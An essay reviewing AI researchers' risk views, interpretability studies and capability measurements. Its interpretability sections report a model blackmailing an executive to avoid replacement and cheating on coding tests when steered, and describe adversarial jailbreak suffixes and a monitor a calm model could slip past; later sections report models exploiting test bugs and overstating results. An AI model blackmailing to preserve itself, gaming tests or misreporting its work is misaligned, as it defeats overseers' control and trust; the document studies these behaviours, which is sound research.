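Larger surveys better show how many researchers are worried, but their best-known questions do not cover what kind of thing researchers think AI is. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 researchers who received one version of the question. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers. Over half of them put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

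A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. In June and July 2024, the team asked AI researchers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most. Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

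The same researcher could easily have given both kinds of answer, putting the chance of extinction at 5 per cent but naming misinformation as the greatest worry because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes such doubts about its survey's methods to misunderstandings. Asking for a single greatest worry also has a limitation, since it leaves out a researcher's other worries.

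O'Donovan and colleagues infer from their results that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. One respondent who fits this description well does not fear a rogue superintelligence but worries a lot about what people would do with much less intelligent AI. Others who named malicious use may hold the same view, but their answers are also consistent with expecting machines to have dangerous goals eventually and thinking that criminals will do harm sooner.

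Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent.

### How fast AI will improve, and where people work

Many researchers were unworried because they did not expect current methods to produce very powerful AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes this has little reason to form a view about what AGI would want.

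Interviews suggest that these expectations vary by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common reasons were that it would make every other risk worse and that society would not adapt in time, and neither depends on whether AI has human-like or alien motives. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample can't show how common these views are, because many of the 25 had published on the subject or were personally recommended.

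Interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Company researchers said that they had watched from the inside as several rounds of objections were proved wrong, and that academics were out of touch. Academics described a culture in which criticism shows competence and talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Some company staff said that academics who strongly believe in rapid progress often leave to join the companies. If so, working at a company only partly explains its researchers' beliefs, because some already held them when they joined.

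O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. The interviews don't fit this pattern well, because the company researchers were more confident. Their confidence has so far proved better justified. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than AI experts had expected.

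"Industry" is too broad a category to explain who is worried. The 14 or so industry staff in Field's survey were the group most inclined to call the risk overstated. Yet in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. The signatories were self-selected, so they don't represent all their colleagues, but they show that working in industry doesn't rule out concern. The statement doesn't mention drives or hostile motives, so a person can sign it because of what AI will be able to do and how quickly, without taking a position on machine minds.

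Expecting AGI soon explains why people regard the problem as urgent, but whether they worry also depends on whether they think anyone could control it. Someone who expects AGI soon and trusts that people could switch it off has a reason to welcome it.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Field suggests that many sceptics have never encountered the case for worry, rather than having rejected it. Only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The abstract describes the 21 per cent as those who had heard of the term, which implies less familiarity than they reported.) Among respondents who knew a good deal about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

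Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly related to overall concern. Its correlation with calling catastrophic risk overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, in which case the worry causes the knowledge. And the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse Field's explanation and attribute the worry to ignorance of engineering.

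In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four texts to read, then had them rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of how studying the subject would change people's views. But some of the best-known sceptics must already know the subject well, since LeCun has argued about instrumental convergence with Russell and Thorstad wrote a paper against it. Unfamiliarity may explain why many researchers have no firm opinion, but it explains little about the views of the people who lead the debate.

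### Money and ideology

LeCun explained others' worry in an interview by saying that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its effort to AI risk. He called it "super toxic" and said that its followers inside AI companies suffer from paranoia. He also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded", and pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to a co-founder of a large philanthropy aligned with the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

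LeCun has commercial interests too. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models for industry (Constantin 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*), and Alexander describes it as a $3 billion business. It stands to gain if customers think the makers of language models are careless, and to lose if the public comes to fear AI in general. But LeCun published his argument about dominance with Zador in 2019, long before he had this company to promote. He worked for Facebook at the time, so he had an interest then as well.

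Some critics accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful or to get rivals banned. Alexander replies that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Amodei worked in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo also refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is good evidence against a simple financial motive.

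An early start and a willingness to lose money are a weaker answer to LeCun, who accuses his opponents of sincerely believing something foolish, because people committed to an ideology would show both, as would people who are right. The surveys are a better reply. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were mostly academics with no company affiliation, and it would be surprising if most of those who put the risk at 10 per cent or more had got the idea from one small movement. The movement's influence more plausibly explains the very high estimates common among people who work on safety full-time.

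In Field's survey, safety researchers, who study the danger, were the least inclined to call it overstated, and industry staff, who build products, were the most inclined, so both groups held views that suited their jobs. Academics were much closer to industry, at 3.27 against 3.57, although many of them have no product to sell. That makes it harder to attribute the lack of concern to commercial interest alone.

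It is also unclear whether the movement's interests favour more worry about AI or less. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. Williams thinks they are too willing to see AI built, whereas LeCun, who also objects to their influence in the industry, thinks they are too frightened of it.

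## How far the inner workings of AI systems resemble human thought

Researchers have looked inside AI systems and found both resemblances to human thought and strange features, sometimes in the same network.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

The oldest evidence that AI systems work differently from human minds comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) may label a photograph of a dog "cat" after changes too small for a person to notice. Tiny changes can do this because their effects add up across a picture's many pixels. A simple classifier might multiply each of 150,000 pixel values by 0.001 or −0.001, add up the results and answer "cat" if the total is high enough. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that favours "cat" raises the total by 1.5.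 Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.004.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the changes that fool image classifiers exploit meaningless flaws or real patterns. They altered pictures so that a classifier mistook each one for something else, relabelled each picture with the classifier's wrong answer, and trained a new network on only these pictures. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with, say, cats or dogs, but that people don't use to recognise them. The first classifier had learned these patterns, and an attacker could exploit them because people couldn't see them.

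Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings look like a jumble of programming terms and stray punctuation. Marks and colleagues, discussing this work, doubt that the network predicts a helpful character would give in to such nonsense. They suggest that the string corrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, like getting a story's author drunk. The attack pushes the reply to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here's", and the network then continues to comply.

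That may be the right explanation, but it doesn't make the system safer. A model can refuse every harmful request that a person would think to write and still comply with one that no person would write. The 2023 attacks don't show how easily someone could fool a current model, so an assessor has to search for attacks again on each new model. A successful attack proves that a network relies on something people don't notice, but it isn't evidence that the network has strange goals. Carlsmith could therefore treat errors on doctored pictures as a tolerable fault in a useful classifier.

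### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does a simple sum. They replaced part of the network with a more readable copy, made of features like the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, and followed how the features influenced one another. They then altered the same features in the original network to check that the answer changed as expected.

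For 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and it learned to do sums through a separate process that never required its method to match its explanation. People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached a judgement, so the mismatch isn't inhuman in itself. But it means an assessor can't rely on a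 model's explanation to learn how the model works.

The model's answers wouldn't reveal the method either. If the rough estimate came out at 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so a teacher who saw the model's answer would probably think it had made the same error.

The method is unusual, but it is real arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number and the journal's founding date together give the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another method that schools don't teach, in which a model represents numbers as positions on circles of different sizes. To add 6 and 8, it simultaneously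 computes the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

On other tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku takes steps that a person would recognise. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features for Texas and then answers Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for a possible final word before it starts the line. In a test on 25 poems, forcing a different word into this plan made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The same model can therefore plan a rhyme much as a person might, even though it adds numbers in a way people don't. These cases show that a mechanism exists in one model, but not how common it is.

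### Whether networks converge on the same picture of the world

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that large networks are better at finding these and tend to settle on simple ones. If they are right, and if human brains use much the same model, an advanced AI might understand the world much as people do, despite its alien circuitry.

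Huh and colleagues tested whether vision networks and language models represent the same things in similar ways. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each network's representation and counted how many appeared on both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

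Later tests have mostly weakened the case for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large networks can score higher by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304, and researchers usually report the best match. They measured the effect of luck by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. For one common measure, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement between networks about which items are neighbours hardly changed. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend, which would leave convergence in the overall layout an open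 question.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, made the neighbour test harder by adding millions of items to the collection. With 15 million items, the score for one pairing of a vision network with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still well above chance but less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 under similar conditions. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. In a small collection, for example, the nearest match to a picture of a car is just another car in both kinds of network. In a large one, the vision network's nearest match is a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

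All these tests compare machines with other machines. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis predicts that if brains share the same representation, larger models and models trained on more kinds of task and data should match recordings of brain activity more closely. Huh and colleagues offer some direct evidence that models resemble people. The distances between colours that language models learn from text closely match the distances people perceive. But they warn that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, so networks could become more human-like because of what people choose to build, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

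Work on vision supports that warning. In *Nature* in 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported that vision networks trained in the usual way did not capture all the levels at which people organise objects, from fine distinctions to broad categories. They trained one network to imitate human judgements of similarity and used it to adjust others. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements better and performed better on unfamiliar pictures.

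Even networks with similar representations may use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Their representations were more alike on problems they all failed (similarity 0.897) than on problems they all solved (0.830). One would expect the opposite if a shared picture of reality produced the right answers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that testing the hypothesis of a shared picture may require examining what networks do with their representations, because similarity between patterns of activity can be spurious.

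Agreement on broad categories helps assessors because it makes it more likely that a network has some pattern corresponding to "deception" and that researchers can find it. But the hard cases in safety often depend on details, such as whether a true but misleading answer counts as deception, and the networks in these tests agreed least on details.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, without using the word for it. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting vectors are much like the persona vectors for traits such as evil.

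The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The main dimension runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates with people's ratings at 0.81. The next runs from calm to intense and correlates at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, because even a simple analysis of how people use emotion words might produce a similar arrangement. The result confirms the accepted view that the model has learned how people write about emotions.

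Altering the vectors gave more informative results. In one test, the model reads company emails revealing that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model, because the final one recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. With its vectors unaltered, the early version blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Slightly strengthening the vector for "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved the "desperate" vector from strongly suppressed to strongly boosted, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. In one example they examined closely, the boosted model cheated without any sign of desperation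 in what it wrote.

Many of these effects are what one would expect in a person. Strong anger even ruined the blackmail, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage over the executive. Unlike human emotions, though, the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same vectors are used for the user, the Assistant and characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker and found no convincing sign of one, though the network can use earlier text to recover what a speaker felt. They call these patterns functional emotions and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

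The experiment is strong evidence that a human-like concept can cause misbehaviour in this model, but weaker evidence about how often that happens without intervention. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that blackmail also has other causes inside the network, some not human-like.

### What researchers can recognise

Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, works best for finding things people already have concepts for. Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of English words, so their method could not have found a state with no name. Lindsey and colleagues label a feature by reading examples of text that activate it, which is difficult if the examples have nothing obvious in common. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Marks and colleagues, who describe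 assistants as characters, raise the related concern that patterns a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones it learns from scratch later, which would make assistants look more human-like than they are.

A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a model handles 30 of every 100 prompts in a human-like way and the other 70 in a strange way. If researchers can explain 60 per cent of the human-like cases but only 10 per cent of the strange ones, they will explain 18 human-like cases and 7 strange ones. If they publish those 25 cases, 72 per cent of the published cases will look human-like, even though the model handles only 30 per cent of prompts that way.

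The unexplained cases may not be alien, because a familiar process can also be too complicated to follow. Researchers can find strange mechanisms when a task is simple enough. To study how a model adds, Lindsey and colleagues plotted when each feature was active across all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible betrayal by a model this way, but the team's method does mark the parts of a computation that its readable copy of the model fails to reproduce. An assessor who receives a reassuring explanation of a model's decision should ask how much the decision depended on those parts.

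### Shared concepts and different motives

Even if a model's concepts matched ours perfectly, we could not tell from that what the model would try to do. A fraud investigator and a fraudster have the same concept of fraud, and understanding it better helps each of them do a very different job. Activity in a network can mislead for the same reason. In one blackmail test, the activation of the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read about someone else's desperation, in an email where an executive begged a colleague to keep an affair secret.

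A strange mechanism can produce ordinary behaviour. A company that uses Claude for its accounts needs the totals to be right, and it makes little difference whether the model adds numbers the way people do. Strangeness matters more when it makes a system fail in situations that nobody thought to test, as happens with adversarial examples. Familiar mechanisms carry risks too, since desperation, for example, can lead people to blackmail.

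Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a surge of desperation or anger would trigger extra checks. Such a monitor might well catch an assistant about to do something rash, but it would be less useful against one that misbehaved calmly. When the researchers suppressed the vector for nervousness, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. A system pursuing a goal unrelated to any human emotion might not trigger the checks at all.

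## Which framing better predicts what AI can do

A model can add correctly by a method that no school teaches, so its inner workings are an uncertain guide to its abilities. Researchers can test those abilities directly. If AI's abilities are human-like, it should struggle with tasks that people find hard, and success at one task should predict success at others that a person with the same skill could do. The alien framing implies that both patterns will often fail, but it doesn't specify on which tasks, so no single result could refute it. A fairer test would measure how much knowing people's performance on a task improves forecasts of AI's performance, and whether some other fact about the task would improve them more.

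### How success falls as tasks get longer

The best evidence for the human-like framing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They summarised each model's ability as a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long it can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

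METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, it succeeds 77 per cent of the time on a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and 23 per cent of the time on a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer.

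METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

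How long a task takes a person therefore helps predict whether a model will manage it. This doesn't quite show that people and machines find the same things hard, because a longer task also offers more chances to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure per minute would explain much of the pattern. At a constant risk, a model with a 60-minute horizon would succeed at 84 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 6 per cent of four-hour ones. An entirely alien machine that made occasional mistakes would show the same kind of decline.

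The pattern also does not hold at every task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose much as METR assumes.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With a β of 0.6, the formula gives it a 44 to 59 per cent chance of success on any task lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. But according to METR, it always succeeded at about a third of those tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length therefore determined the outcome of most of them. This pattern isn't necessarily alien, because a human programmer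 also does some two-hour jobs reliably and fails at others. Judging whether it is alien would require knowing whether skilled people also failed the tasks that GPT-5 always failed. METR's usual measure of difficulty can't show that, because it averages the times of successful human attempts and leaves out the failures.

The headline figure also has limits. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an hour on its scale means an hour of a new recruit's work. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite it released in January 2026 took eight hours or more. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

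The trend in METR's time horizons is much better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated how much errors in the human times could affect both. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests so often that its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

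### Work that a program can't mark

METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the models are improving. METR rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

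This gap counts against the human-like framing more than GPT-5's unevenness does, because a person who can finish a week of unfamiliar programming can usually also judge what is worth programming. However, METR had only a few judgement tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on work that its own researchers hand to them, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures appear in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026):

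| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success again falls as tasks take humans longer, even on real work not designed as a test, but the horizons are far shorter. Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with a working week on METR's suite. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam (2026) reached the same figure for OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and found that estimates derived from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 times as long.

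Part of that gap comes from the units. An experienced researcher gets more done in an hour than the newcomers METR timed, so "a two-hour task" at OpenAI contains more work. Researchers may also hand over questions that turn out to have no good answer. OpenAI warns that its mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate. It would be hard to explain a factor of 33 this way, though, and other employers have found something similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

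Within OpenAI's work, the pattern of AI agents' successes and failures looks fairly human-like. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Most engineers would also rather monitor a training run than write that software.

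### What people expected of earlier models

Studies from 2023 and 2024 tested the second rule, that success at one task predicts success at others. The models they used are long out of date, but people still reason the way the participants did.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed participants a question and whether a language model or a person had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same answerer would get a second question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. Participants predicted fairly well when they thought the answerer was human and much worse when it was a model. Their expectations were consistent enough for a program to predict, so they weren't guessing at random but applying a theory of ability that works for people.

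As a result, where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A weak model makes such obvious errors that people trust it with only 20 questions. It gets 19 right, for a total of 10 points. People trust a stronger model with 80 questions. It gets 68 right, but its 12 errors bring the total to −40. Its users are worse off because its successes led them to trust it with questions it then got wrong.

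*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compares the performance of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models with how hard people found the same items. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The models did better on items that people found easier, as the human-like framing predicts. But even the newer models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. They were also less likely than early models to avoid questions they couldn't answer, and people checking the answers often missed the errors.

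That combination matters for safety. An employer who gives a new accountant some easy sums and sees no errors can reasonably stop checking easy sums. Zhou and colleagues' results show that this inference failed for the models they tested, although the models were still more likely to get harder sums wrong.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued that the best way to predict a language model's failures is to ask what it was trained to do. They expected a network trained to predict text to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. A person decoding letter by letter might be a little slower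 on the improbable sentence but would use the same method for both.

Newer models have largely overcome the weakness, though the pattern persisted after the first big improvement. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it decoded 92 per cent of the probable messages and 47 per cent of the improbable ones. By autumn 2026 people were using general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, as AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). One engineer used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Old letters mostly contain sensible sentences, so these successes don't prove that improbable text is no longer harder to decode.

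McCoy and colleagues' approach has held up better than the figures they reported. Like the alien framing, it predicts that AI's abilities will be uneven, but it also predicts where the unevenness will appear.

### Theorems and training methods

The widest gap in AI's abilities in 2026 is between mathematics and research on AI itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that an internal Claude model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A week earlier OpenAI had released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts, who works in the field, described them in *The poly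 Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

Yet in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

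The contrast has limited significance because great mathematicians aren't usually great engineers, and the models behind the theorems were unreleased and probably stronger than the two in Epoch AI's test. Still, the direction of the gap is surprising. Far fewer people can settle a famous open problem than can improve a training method, so a forecaster who ranked the two tasks by how rare the human skill is would have expected AI to improve training methods first.

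Reinforcement learning with automatic checking explains the order better. A program can quickly check a proof, but finding out whether a research idea is promising may take weeks of expensive experiments. The same difference separates METR's software tasks from its judgement tasks. OpenAI's researchers also complain about their agents' judgement, and when interviewers asked them about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people.

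How easily a task can be checked only roughly predicts whether AI can do it. Code for running a finished model is easy to test for speed and correctness, yet OpenAI's agents fail at most complex tasks that involve writing it. The researchers also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Such insights are hard to check, so if checkability were a reliable guide, AI would contribute them last. Forecasters should expect hard-to-check abilities to lag, but they shouldn't assume that those abilities won't improve.

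A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on others, so Epoch AI can put models on a single scale. People's test scores are correlated in a similar way. The exceptions among models tend to be modest. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, against 167 in software for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But the scale only compares models with one another. If every model did worse at counting objects than at calculus, the model that was best at calculus could still be the best at counting, and an assessor who knew only its overall score couldn't tell which of the two it would get wrong.

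Estimates of risk should depend mainly on which dangerous tasks are easy to check. Breaking into a computer is easy to check because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, which may be why AI improved at hacking faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Running a long political or military campaign gives much slower and vaguer feedback. A system could therefore become excellent at hacking while remaining poor at strategy. Anyone who assumed that the two skills improve together would either miss the danger from its hacking or exaggerate the danger from its strategy.

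### LeCun's cats, drivers and children

LeCun has compared AI with people and animals more often than almost anyone else in the field, usually to argue that machines are still far behind. Mims (2024) summed up LeCun's view in a *Wall Street Journal* headline, *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, LeCun asked why systems that could pass the bar exam couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher like a ten-year-old.

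LeCun also calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain 20 megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. That is about 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time, and he concluded that text alone could not lead to human-level intelligence. His argument is weak because it assumes that the number of bytes measures how much there is to learn. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and children born blind still come to understand the world.

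Several of his claims are definite enough to check.

| Date | LeCun's claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it | Wrong. GPT-4 answered such questions 14 months later |
| March 2024 | AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can | Right about the amount of practice at the time, but driverless taxis were already carrying passengers |
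| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody in their right mind will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Open until 2030, but the leading systems still rely on them |
| March 2025 | Scaled-up language models will retrieve answers, not invent solutions to new problems | Wrong in mathematics, at least for language models with further training |

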